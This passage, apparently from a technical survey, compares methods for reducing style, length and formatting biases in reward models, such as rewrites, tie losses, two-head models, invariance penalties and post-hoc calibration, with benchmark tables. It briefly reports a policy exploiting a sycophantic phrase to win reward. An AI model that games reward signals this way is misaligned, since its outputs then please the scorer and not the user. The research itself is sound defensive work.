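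$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}},\qquad\lambda=1.$$

Suppose one of the summaries uses bullet points and the reward model scores it 2 points higher than the other under both prompts. Under the original prompt, it could score higher because it is a better summary. Under the question about serial communication, neither summary helps, so the 2 points must come from the bullets or some other irrelevant difference. The tie loss is 1.13 at this margin and 0.69 at zero, so training can lower it by shrinking the bonus for bullets.

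Training can also lower the loss by making the bonus for bullets depend on relevance. Let $v$ be 1 if a response is relevant to the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and suppose the reward is $aq+b\,m\,v$. The bonus then vanishes under an unrelated prompt, so the tie loss is already at its minimum and doesn't correct $b$, however large it is. Srivastava and colleagues similarly say that bullet points should earn a reward only if the content is relevant. This leaves open whether a relevant answer should score higher for having bullets, as do RRM's ties.

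Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between relevant answers, which they made by having the language model rewrite the rejected response to match the substance of the chosen one while keeping the rejected response's style. These ties gave Crome its best score on reWordBench, whereas ties under unrelated prompts gave its best score on RewardBench. This fits the idea that unrelated prompts leave some of the style bias in place, although the rewritten responses often didn't fully match the chosen ones. Every version with ties, including one based on paraphrases, did better than training on the better and worse versions alone.

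The training data came from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After the same kind of filter as in RRM, the final set was about 3.5 times as large. The table gives accuracy in per cent for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT, averaged over three training runs. The last column is accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

| Training | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench | UltraFeedback |
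|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pairwise model** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 60.0 | 74.6 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 64.7 | 75.2 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| **Bradley–Terry classifier** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 61.5 | 74.6 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 65.7 | 74.8 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 69.8 | 74.0 |

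Accuracy on UltraFeedback hardly differs between the three methods, so a developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the same source would see little benefit. On reWordBench, however, Crome beats ordinary training by 12.7 points as a pairwise model and by 8.3 as a classifier.

Much of that improvement is in general accuracy rather than robustness. The ordinary pairwise model scores 21 points lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, and Crome scores 15 points lower. For the classifiers, the gap is 17.7 points with ordinary training, 15.7 with Crome and 17.8 with RRM, although RRM scores four points higher than ordinary training on both benchmarks. The comparison is rough, since each transformation in reWordBench applies to only some of the pairs.

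RRM's effects also depend heavily on the data and the type of model. Here, its pairwise version lost accuracy on Safety and gained accuracy on Reasoning, the reverse of the original experiment. RLHFlow-Preference contains a dataset of safety comparisons, which may have offset the ties between safe and unsafe responses.

Crome's results depend partly on the language model that writes the data. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pairwise model scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. It still beat RRM, but its lead on reWordBench shrank from 8.0 points to 3.2. Some of Crome's advantage therefore probably comes from knowledge that the reward model picks up from a stronger model's corrections.

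### DynaCF: rewrites as probes

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses rewrites to find the training pairs that teach a shortcut, then gives those pairs less weight. It doesn't train on the rewrites themselves.

Before training, a program makes up to four rewrites of each chosen response, or up to six for code. It strips Markdown, cuts repetition, neutralises confident or flattering phrases, and shortens responses that are much longer than the rejected one. Rewrites of mathematics and code must keep every number. They must also keep at least 85% of the words and symbols for mathematics and 75% for code, compared with 55% in other domains. If no rewrite passes these checks, the pair keeps its full weight.

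During training, the current reward model scores the rewrites. Let $m$ be the margin of the original pair and $m_k$ the margin when the $k$-th of $K$ rewrites replaces the chosen response. The pair's sensitivity $s$ and its weight $w$ are

$$s=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K|m-m_k|+\mu\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbb{1}[m_k<0],\qquad w=\max(0.1,\;1-\gamma s),$$

where $\mu$ sets the penalty for rewrites that lose to the rejected response, and $\gamma$ is 1 in the main experiments. The training loss for the pair is $-w\ln\sigma(m)$.

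For example, suppose the margin is 0.9 and two rewrites lower it to 0.6 and −0.1. The average shift is 0.65, and one of the two rewrites makes the margin negative. With $\mu=0.2$, the sensitivity is 0.75 and the weight is 0.25, so the pair has a quarter of its usual influence.

The formula measures the shift in points of reward instead of as a share of the margin, so a pair whose margin falls from 8 to 7 gets the minimum weight even though its ranking is secure. The second term also penalises pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly before the rewrite, but these may just be difficult and could be among the most useful in the data.

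Liu and colleagues trained reward models from two sizes of Qwen 3 on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the first three columns from RM-Bench.

| Base model and training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
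| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

Easy stays the same and Normal rises, so the improvement on Hard is not a new bias towards plain text. But most of the style bias remains. The smaller model scores 41 points lower on Hard than on Easy, and its 50.0% on Hard is no better than guessing. Most of its improvement is in safety (8.2 points) and chat (5.7), with 1.9 points in mathematics and 0.8 in code.

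The timing of the measurement mattered a lot. DynaCF normally uses the ordinary loss for the first 5% of training, then updates the weights throughout the rest. The next table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model when the weights were updated less often.

| When sensitivity is measured | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Once, before training | 88.7 | 72.1 | 38.5 |
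| Once, after the first 5% | 90.0 | 73.2 | 40.2 |
| Every 20% of training | 90.6 | 75.2 | 44.1 |
| Every 10% of training | 90.8 | 76.1 | 46.3 |
| Every 5% of training | 91.0 | 77.2 | 48.4 |
| Throughout training | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |

Weights fixed before training were worse than no weights. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model has not learned any shortcuts for the scores to measure at that point, so the scores are mostly noise and reduce the influence of good pairs.

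Updating the weights also guards against over-correction. DynaCF rewrites only chosen responses, so it reduces the weight of pairs in which the list wins but not of those in which it loses. In the example with 1,000 pairs, removing a list changes the margin by $b$. If the weights were fixed when $b$ was 0.64, each pair won by the list would have a weight of 0.36, and training would end at $b=\ln(0.36\times655/345)\approx-0.38$, a preference for plain text. With continual updates, the weights rise again as $b$ shrinks. If no rewrite loses to the rejected response, $b$ settles at about 0.29, which is still a preference for lists but a weaker one.

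Liu and colleagues also tried training on the rewrites, by pairing each with the rejected response and labelling the rewrite as chosen. The average over the three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% when this extra loss had a weight of 0.1, and to 73.8% with a weight of 0.3. These differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. It doesn't test labelling a chosen response and its own rewrite as a tie, which would target the style more directly.

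### What the methods assume

| Method | What must be known in advance | What the rewriter must do | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Nothing about the bias | No rewriter | 3.4 times as many pairs |
| Bias in rejected responses | The exact feature | Add the feature without making the response better than the chosen one | 500 to 1,000 rewritten pairs per feature |
| Crome | What makes an answer good | Make a response better or worse on one attribute | 3.5 times as many pairs, and about ten rewrites per original pair |
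| DynaCF | Broad types of style | Keep the substance | 12 to 13% more computation |

A bad rewrite does the most harm when it becomes a training example with a definite label. If GPT-4o adds useful facts while lengthening a rejected response, the pair trains the reward model to give useful facts lower scores. Crome has the same weakness whenever its language model mistakes a worse answer for a better one. In DynaCF, a rewrite that loses important content makes the reward model look too sensitive, so the pair gets less weight. The reward model then learns less from a good example, but it doesn't learn anything false.

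Methods that don't require a named bias can cover unexpected ones, such as Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces between words. DynaCF's rules would probably miss this preference, and nobody would have thought to add triple spaces to rejected responses. RRM and Crome could in principle reduce the preference, but only if some responses in their data had triple spaces. Crome also leaves a language model to judge which attributes count as quality. The model correctly counted format as one for the request for a table, but it could wrongly do the same for a question that needs a single sentence.

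None of the four methods directly teaches a reward model when a list is appropriate. Adding lists to rejected responses penalises lists even under prompts where steps or items would help the reader. DynaCF reduces the weight of a pair if removing the bullets from a packing list lowers its score, even though the score should fall in that case. Ties under unrelated prompts avoid this mistake because they don't train the model on lists in relevant answers, but for the same reason they can leave an unwanted bonus for lists in place. A developer who wants lists to count only where they help needs pairs that differ in formatting, both under prompts where a list helps and under prompts where it doesn't, with labels from people who have considered what each prompt calls for.

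## Building invariance into the loss or the architecture

The methods described so far change the training pairs or their weights. A developer can instead add a penalty to the loss that grows when the score changes with style. The developer can also give the network an extra output that captures the effect of style during training, and discard that output afterwards.

### Consistency between paraphrases

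Wu and colleagues penalised differences between the score of a response and the score of its paraphrase. They used the regression loss, in which the score should match a rating $s$, and had Llama-3-70B write a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of each response $y$. The new loss was

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,\qquad \alpha=10.$$

If a response with a rating of 3 scores 2.8 and its paraphrase scores 2.2, the first term of the loss is 0.04 and the penalty is 3.6, so training works almost entirely to bring the two scores closer together.

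For comparison, they trained a second model on the paraphrases as ordinary extra examples with the same ratings. This also brings the scores together, but weakly. If $\bar r$ is the average of the two scores and $\delta$ is their difference, the augmented loss is

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\big(r(x,\tilde y)-s\big)^2=2(\bar r-s)^2+\tfrac12\delta^2.$$

Relative to the term for accuracy, the weight on $\delta^2$ is about forty times smaller than with the explicit penalty.

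All the models started from an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3. The researchers trained them on HelpSteer2, a set of open-ended conversations rated on five scales, and combined the five ratings into one score. The table gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench before and after the reWordBench transformations, in per cent, and the drop in percentage points.

| Category | Training | Original | Transformed | Drop under paraphrase | Drop under other changes |
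|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| | Augmented | 93.0 | 80.8 | 3.1 | 12.7 |
| | Penalised | 90.5 | 82.6 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| | Augmented | 67.5 | 54.6 | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| | Penalised | 66.4 | 57.7 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| | Augmented | 79.8 | 72.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| | Penalised | 78.9 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
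| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| | Augmented | 85.2 | 67.0 | 4.9 | 19.3 |
| | Penalised | 84.9 | 69.1 | 5.5 | 16.6 |

The penalty reduced the overall drop in every category, but it also lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 1.7 to 5.7 points. On Safety, the penalised model was less accurate than the standard one even after the transformations. Only part of the improvement comes from the penalised model starting closer to 50%, which left its accuracy less room to fall. On Chat Hard, the transformations removed 81% of the standard model's lead over guessing and 53% of the penalised model's.

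Wu and colleagues conclude that training on paraphrases generalises to very different transformations. The last column supports this, but the paraphrase column casts doubt on whether the model learned to recognise equivalent wordings. On Chat Hard, the drop under paraphrase shrank only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the drop under other changes halved. On Reasoning, the paraphrase drop grew, although that figure is hard to interpret because the paper also lists mathematics and code as excluded from paraphrasing.

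A more plausible explanation is that the penalty made the scores smoother, so that any small change in the text affects them less. One transformation puts the chosen response in front of the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it, and leaves both responses untouched. The drop under this transformation shrank as $\alpha$ grew, even though Wu and colleagues had paraphrased only responses. Smoother scores would also explain the lower accuracy on the original pairs, since a small difference in the text often decides which response is better. But shrinking every score by the same factor would leave all rankings unchanged, so the penalty must have weakened the parts of the score that vary with wording relative to the parts that don't.

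Formatting may be among the parts that don't vary. The instructions told Llama to paraphrase each text "while maintaining the style", so lists and bold text probably survived in most cases. The penalty could then even strengthen a preference for them. Suppose the ratings depend only on quality $q$, and a marker $m$ has a correlation $c$ with $q$, both scaled to a variance of 1. A paraphrase changes the reward model's reading of $q$ by a mean squared amount $\tau^2$ but leaves $m$ alone. For the score $aq+bm$, the loss is smallest at

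$$a=\frac{1-c^2}{1-c^2+\alpha\tau^2},\qquad b=(1-a)\,c.$$

Without the penalty, $a=1$ and $b=0$, so the marker has no effect. With $\alpha=10$, $c=0.3$ and $\tau^2=0.05$, $a$ falls to 0.65 and $b$ rises to 0.11. The marker now raises the reward slightly because it helps predict the rating and never changes under paraphrase.

In the experiment, the drop shrank least in Reasoning, the category that includes Swap Format. It shrank by about a quarter there, compared with about half in the two chat categories. HelpSteer2 contains no mathematics or code, which may also explain this difference. Developers using this method don't have to name a bias, but the penalty covers only what the rewriter changes, so they would need copies with different markup to target formatting.

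### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built a reward model with two outputs, or heads, and named it after the god who gave up an eye for wisdom. Both heads are linear layers on the same internal features. One gives a score for quality, $r_Q$, and the other a score for length, $r_L$. The Bradley–Terry loss uses their sum,

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r_Q(x,y^+)+r_L(x,y^+)-r_Q(x,y^-)-r_L(x,y^-)\big).$$

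This loss alone doesn't determine how to divide the score between the heads. *ODIN* argues that all heads but one need supervision, which is easy to provide for length because a program can count tokens. If $\ell$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch, the extra term is

$$\big|\rho(r_Q,\ell)\big|-\rho(r_L,\ell).$$

This term reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head tracks length perfectly and the quality head has no correlation with it. A further term pushes the weight vectors of the two heads to be orthogonal. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both terms, so the method also normalises the weights. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only $r_Q$.

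The length head is meant to fit the $bm$ term of the two-feature reward $aq+bm$. It can account for the annotators' preference for length, so the quality head doesn't have to.

The researchers trained the model from Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, on 22,065 human comparisons. Kendall's rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the quality head still did far better when the chosen response was the longer one:

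| Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen response is longer | Accuracy when the rejected response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Quality head | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The chosen response was the longer one in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary model ranked the longer response first in about 78% of pairs, and the quality head did so in about 73%. That is a much smaller change than you would expect from the fall in correlation.

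Both results can be true because the correlation compares responses to different prompts, whereas a ranking compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose half of all prompts get answers of 50 and 150 words, which score 1.25 and 2.25. The other half get answers of 450 and 550 words, which score 1 and 2. The longer answer to each prompt always scores one point higher, but the correlation between length and score is zero because scores in the second group are 0.25 lower. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't prevent this, because adding a constant to both scores for a prompt leaves the margin between them unchanged.

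The 73% doesn't prove that the quality head was biased, since the longer responses may have been better. A test with rewrites of different lengths would show whether it was. Calculating the correlation from differences within each pair, instead of from separate responses, would close the loophole.

### Extending the two heads to bold and lists

Zhang and colleagues replaced the token count with the number of bold words or list items. As in *ODIN*, the loss makes one head track this count and keeps the other, the quality head, uncorrelated with it. They write that they evaluated the model with the head that tracks the count, but they must have meant the quality head, which the method requires and which fits the results. The head that tracks the count would score the bold version of a response higher nearly every time, whereas the reported win rates are close to 50%. It would also be almost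 useless on their version of RewardBench, from which they had removed pairs where only one response had the formatting pattern.

Bold text is rare, so the correlation is unstable. At the rate in UltraFeedback, a batch of 128 chosen responses contains about four with bold on average. If only one response in a batch has bold, the correlation is zero only when that response's score equals the average of the others. The penalty then pulls its score toward that average, even if the response is excellent or terrible.

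Zhang and colleagues fixed this by reordering the data so that pairs with the pattern appear together, and by skipping the penalty in batches that have no such pairs. The table shows the results in per cent. The first two columns are win rates for the formatted version in the removal test, where 50% is neutral, and the others are accuracy on the filtered RewardBench.

| Training | Bold wins | List wins | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
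|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Two heads for bold | 56.0 | – | 84.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| Two heads for bold, reordered | 54.5 | – | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| Two heads for lists | – | 57.0 | 98.4 | 71.6 | 82.9 | 88.9 |
| Two heads for lists, reordered | – | 54.0 | 98.4 | 72.9 | 83.6 | 89.4 |
| Both patterns, reordered | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
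| Pairs with either pattern deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |

Without reordering, removing the preference for bold lowered accuracy on Chat by 14 points. Reordering recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy and left the preference for bold about as low. The same penalty weight of 0.1 did less harm to accuracy for lists, probably because lists are more than ten times as common as bold in UltraFeedback. Doubling the weight without reordering reduced accuracy for lists too, to 92.7% on Chat and 76.3% on Safety.

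The removal test compares two versions of the same answer, so the loophole in the correlation can't explain these win rates. Training did remove most of the preference for bold and lists.

Deleting every pair in which a response had bold or a list made the reward model just as neutral, but it removed 57% of the data. Accuracy was 5 to 8 points lower than with two heads for both patterns, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the smaller dataset. Deletion also removes more of the prompts that ask for instructions or summaries, because these tend to get lists, so the remaining data may have covered fewer tasks. Training on a random sample of the same size would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy came from size alone.

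Zhang and colleagues also used the debiased model to compare answers from eight language models, and the ranking changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first, and Llama-3-70B fell from second to fifth. All four Llama-based models dropped at least one place.

The two-head method requires a program that can count the pattern. The pattern must also vary within both the chosen and the rejected responses, because the loss computes a separate correlation for each group. If every chosen response had a boxed answer and no rejected one did, as in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, neither correlation would be defined. The penalty would then have no effect on the preference for boxes, and deletion would remove every pair.

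### Penalising several shortcuts at once

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, use one loss for several shortcuts. Their method is called PRISM but has no connection with the preference dataset of that name. For each shortcut $j$, a function $\Phi_j$ turns a response into a number. The features are the number of characters, the share of distinct words, and GPT-4o's ratings for qualities such as sycophancy and creativity. A kernel, which is a measure of similarity, then compares the two responses:

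$$K=\sum_j\alpha_j\exp\left(-\frac{\big(\Phi_j(y^+)-\Phi_j(y^-)\big)^2}{\omega_j^2}\right),\qquad\sum_j\alpha_j=1,$$

where $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. $K$ is 1 if the responses match on every feature and close to 0 if they differ greatly on all of them. With $d$ for the margin, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma(d-\lambda_1K)+\lambda_2\sum_j\rho(r,\Phi_j)^2.$$

The kernel works like the offset in Llama 2. It increases the required margin when the two responses are similar in length and tone, so that pairs whose labels these features can't explain have more influence. But $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1 in the experiments, so the kernel increases a pair's gradient by at most about a tenth. $K$ also has the same value whether the chosen response is the longer or the shorter one, so only the correlation term directly opposes a preference for length.

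The choice of features is questionable because one of GPT-4o's ratings is for helpfulness. If the correlation term includes this rating, as the formula implies, the penalty discourages the reward model from giving higher scores to helpful answers. None of the features measures Markdown.

Ye and colleagues trained their model from Llama 3 8B on a mixture of eight public preference datasets. It averaged 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model built from the same base model on the same collection. On RM-Bench, their version based on Llama 3.1 looks much like the 2024 Skywork model of the same size:

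| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Ye and colleagues' model | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 | 43.7 |

The new model's gap between Easy and Hard is slightly larger than Skywork's, so it depends on style at least as much. Yet on the same benchmark, Ye and colleagues report that its scores have almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. A preference for Markdown, which the penalty doesn't cover, could explain part of this discrepancy. The rest may come from the loophole in the two-head model for length, since scores can be uncorrelated with length across all prompts even if the longer answer to each prompt scores higher.

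The method can cover any number of shortcuts, but the developer must list each one and provide a way to measure it. For a formatting bias, counting bold words and list items would be cheaper and more reliable than using ratings from GPT-4o.

### Independence and counterfactual invariance

Correlation penalties try to enforce invariance without any rewrites. The theory behind this comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Write $X(z)$ for the version of a text in which an irrelevant factor $Z$, such as the amount of bold, has the value $z$. Counterfactual invariance then means that a predictor $f$ gives every version the same output:

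$$f(X(z_1))=f(X(z_2))\qquad\text{whatever }z_1\text{ and }z_2\text{ are}.$$

Since ordinary datasets lack the other versions, Veitch and colleagues worked out what this condition implies for data that a developer does have. Depending on how the data came about, the predictions should be independent of $Z$, or independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label $Y$:

$$f(X)\perp Z\qquad\text{or}\qquad f(X)\perp Z\mid Y.$$

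The two conditions usually conflict. Veitch and colleagues warn that enforcing the wrong one may not produce invariance, or may discard more information than necessary.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* applies both conditions to reward models. It sorts responses into bins by the value of $Z$, such as short, medium and long, and adds a penalty for differences between the distributions of scores in any two bins:

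$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\sum_{b,b'}\text{MMD}(P_b,P_{b'}).$$

Here $P_b$ is the distribution of scores in bin $b$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between distributions that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only if they are identical. This makes the penalty stricter than one based on correlation. If a reward model gave higher scores to responses with a moderate amount of bold than to those with none or a lot, the correlation between score and amount of bold could be zero, but the score distributions would still differ between bins. The conditional version applies the same penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses.

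An experiment on sycophancy shows why the choice of condition matters. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. Suppose a perfect reward model scores correct answers 1 and incorrect ones 0, with or without the phrase. Responses with the phrase average 0.8 and those without it 0.2, so the unconditional penalty penalises a model that is already correct. Among the chosen responses alone, every score is 1, so the conditional penalty is zero. In the experiment, a policy trained with the ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 93% of prompts, compared with 63% for the unconditional version and 20% for the conditional one.

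The conditional version isn't always better. In three sets of reviews, the researchers selected the data so that positive reviews always mentioned a particular topic, such as food. Veitch and colleagues' theory favours the conditional penalty for this kind of bias, and that penalty left less bias than the unconditional one in eight of nine comparisons. But on film reviews it lowered the trained policy's accuracy from about 74% to 59%, while the unconditional version raised it to 88%. On shoe reviews, the conditional version raised accuracy from about 63% to 83%, and the unconditional one hardly changed it.

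For formatting, even a perfectly invariant reward model can fail both conditions. In the earlier example, a reward model that ignored bold still scored responses with bold 1.1 points higher on average, because the stronger language model used bold more often. If the stronger model wins 80% of the pairs, the gap is still 0.64 points among chosen responses and 1.00 among rejected ones. An independence penalty would push the reward model to score the stronger model's responses lower or the weaker model's higher, although nothing is wrong with the scores.

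Independence is necessary for invariance only under the causal graph that *Beyond Reward Hacking* assumes, in which nothing else links the irrelevant factor $Z$ to the substance. Veitch and colleagues note that an omitted common cause of $Z$ and the text can break the connection between independence and invariance. In preference data from several language models, the model that wrote each response is such a cause. Comparing only responses from the same model would remove it. The correlation penalties have the same weakness, though Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it can do little harm in practice.

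The developer must know which factor to penalise, how to measure it and, roughly, why it correlates with the label. Rare features are again a problem, because the penalty can't compare distributions when a bin has only one or two responses in a batch.

### Methods that don't name a bias

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, object that developers can't anticipate every shortcut. Their reward model splits its internal representation of a response into a part that should determine the reward and a part for everything else, such as length or flattery. The reward head receives only the first part. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so the network can't simply discard information.

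A second head is trained to predict the preference from the part of the representation meant for everything other than reward. A gradient reversal layer trains the rest of the network to make that prediction harder. Another penalty limits how much information the reward part can hold. Yang and colleagues report better accuracy on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

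This design has no direct way to identify an artefact. If chosen responses usually contain a box, the box helps to predict the label, so the second head can use it wherever that head has access to it. Training then removes information about the box from the part for everything else, while the ordinary preference loss favours keeping it in the part that determines the reward. The limit on information may remove weak or redundant cues, but a box is a strong cue that takes very little information to store. *ODIN* makes the underlying point that a model can't learn to separate such factors without supervision or built-in assumptions.

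*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* gets extra information from the prompt with a method called CARP, which measures how well a program can reconstruct the prompt from the answer. The idea is that the program can infer the question about boiling water on a mountain from an answer's content, but the bullet points help little.

The researchers collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different large language models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a text by a small number of active features, to reduce each response to 192 active features. A linear decoder then learned to predict the prompt's internal representation in Llama 3 8B from these features. All four responses to a prompt have the same target, so the decoder should rely on what they have in common, and differences in style should average out.

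The squared error $e$ of this prediction is low when the answer fits the prompt. CARP adds it to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$-\ln\sigma\big(d+k(e^+-e^-)\big),$$

where $e^+$ and $e^-$ are the errors for the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response fits the prompt better, the extra term is negative, and the reward model has to learn a larger margin. If it fits worse, the loss is already low and the pair has less influence. In theory, the result is the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error.

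The paper sets $k$ to 64,000 for its larger model. If that value is taken at face value, an error difference of 0.0001 shifts the margin by 6.4 points, which is enough to almost eliminate a pair's gradient. The extra term may therefore act more like a switch that includes or excludes pairs than a gentle correction.

The paper's own test suggests that the error depends on style, although the paper claims that it hardly does. The researchers had a language model make answers longer or more sycophantic while keeping the facts. The decoder gave the original a lower error in 87.7% of cases, whereas an error that ignored style would do so about half the time. CARP seems to penalise padding and flattery, perhaps because the added text dilutes the topic. The error had no correlation with length across different answers, so this is another case in which an effect within each prompt doesn't show up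 in the overall correlation.

The error was lower for the chosen response than for the rejected one in only 48.7% of pairs, no better than chance, so it doesn't measure quality either. The researchers see this as evidence that the error adds something human labels don't contain.

CARP raised the share of correctly ranked RewardBench pairs from 83.2% to 86.8% for a 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 85.9% for RRM on the same data. For a 2-billion-parameter model, it raised the share from 72.5% to 74.5%, but RRM reached 75.5%. Most of the larger model's gain was in Reasoning, while its accuracy fell slightly on Chat and Safety.

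One test used rewrites of helpful answers to measure both invariance and sensitivity. When comparing a longer and a shorter version, the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model favoured the same side about 75% of the time, and CARP reduced this to 52%. When both versions were long but one drifted off topic, the ordinary model chose the relevant version 50% of the time and CARP chose it 64% of the time. The test had only about 100 answers, so the difference in choosing relevant versions is less certain than the difference in length preference.

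Refusals are a problem for CARP because a refusal to help with a crime reveals less about the request than a harmful answer does. The researchers turn off the extra term when the chosen response has a much higher error than the rejected one, which affects about 7% of pairs. A false answer on the right topic can also have a low error, so the reward model still has to learn correctness from the human labels.

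CARP doesn't require anyone to name a bias, but it assumes that habits of style differ between the responses to a prompt. If all four responses to a how-to question use numbered steps, the steps don't average out, and the decoder can treat them as a sign of what the user wanted. This would help if the user had asked for steps, but would be harmful if the language models merely shared the habit. The experiments cover length, sycophancy and relevance, but not formatting.

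## Correcting a reward model after training

Developers can also correct a reward model after training, by adjusting its scores or the internal features that produce them. This avoids retraining and works for downloaded models whose training data are not public. It also helps with biases that nobody knew about when the model was trained. Someone who already uses Skywork-V2-8B and learns that triple spaces raise its scores could correct only that bias.

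### Length penalties

The simplest correction subtracts a constant times the length of the response:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\alpha\,|y|.$$

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested a length penalty of $\alpha=0.001$ per character, a value from earlier work. The penalty lowers the reward by one point for every 1,000 extra characters.

Choosing $\alpha$ is hard because reward models don't share a scale. A one-point penalty would decide the rankings of a model whose scores for a prompt span half a point, but would hardly affect those of a model whose scores span 20 points. Huang and colleagues had this problem when they used reward models to compare language models on AlpacaEval. They prompted five language models to give normal, detailed and concise answers, and measured how much the win rates varied. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7b, the variation was still 37.8%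 after the penalty, compared with 11.8% for the regression described below.

The effect of a length penalty also depends on how much the responses differ in length. About 60% of pairs in RewardBench differ by less than 600 characters, but fewer than 40% do in the AlpacaEval comparison, so the same penalty changes more rankings in AlpacaEval.

### Estimating the bias from the scores

Huang and colleagues' own method estimates the size of the correction instead of asking the developer to choose it. They assume that a score is the sum of an unbiased reward $r^*$ and a bias $b$ that depends only on some measurable feature $c$, such as length:

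$$r(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b\big(c(y)\big).$$

The method predicts the score from length alone and subtracts the prediction. For example, suppose responses of about 500 characters average 1.0 and responses of about 1,500 characters average 2.2. A short answer that scores 1.6 is 0.6 above the average for its length, and a long answer that scores 2.0 is 0.2 below. The long answer was ahead by 0.4 points, but after the correction the short one leads by 0.8.

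Locally weighted regression estimates these averages by fitting a straight line around each length, giving the most weight to responses of similar length. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The method needs no preference labels, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

Applying the regression on top of the length penalty gave the best results, raising the RewardBench scores of 33 classifiers by 3.11 points on average. The regression alone reduced the average size of the rank correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the penalty alone reduced it to 0.21. When Huang and colleagues replaced length with a count of headers, lists and bold strings, the regression raised RewardBench scores by 1.86 points on average.

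These gains don't prove that the method removed a bias. In RewardBench, incorrect mathematics solutions tend to be longer and rejected Safety responses have more lists, so lowering the scores of answers that are long or contain lists would raise accuracy on these examples even if the reward model had no bias.

A more basic problem is the assumption that quality doesn't vary with the feature. The estimated bias is the difference between average scores at two lengths, which Reber and colleagues call the naive method. In the earlier example of a reward model that ignored bold, the regression would subtract the misleading 1.1-point difference, so the corrected model would penalise bold.

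### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has a similar problem when it ranks language models by users' votes, because a model may win votes through its style. The solution in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the organisation that ran the site, was to estimate the effect of style together with the strengths of the models. It adds style covariates to the Bradley–Terry model:

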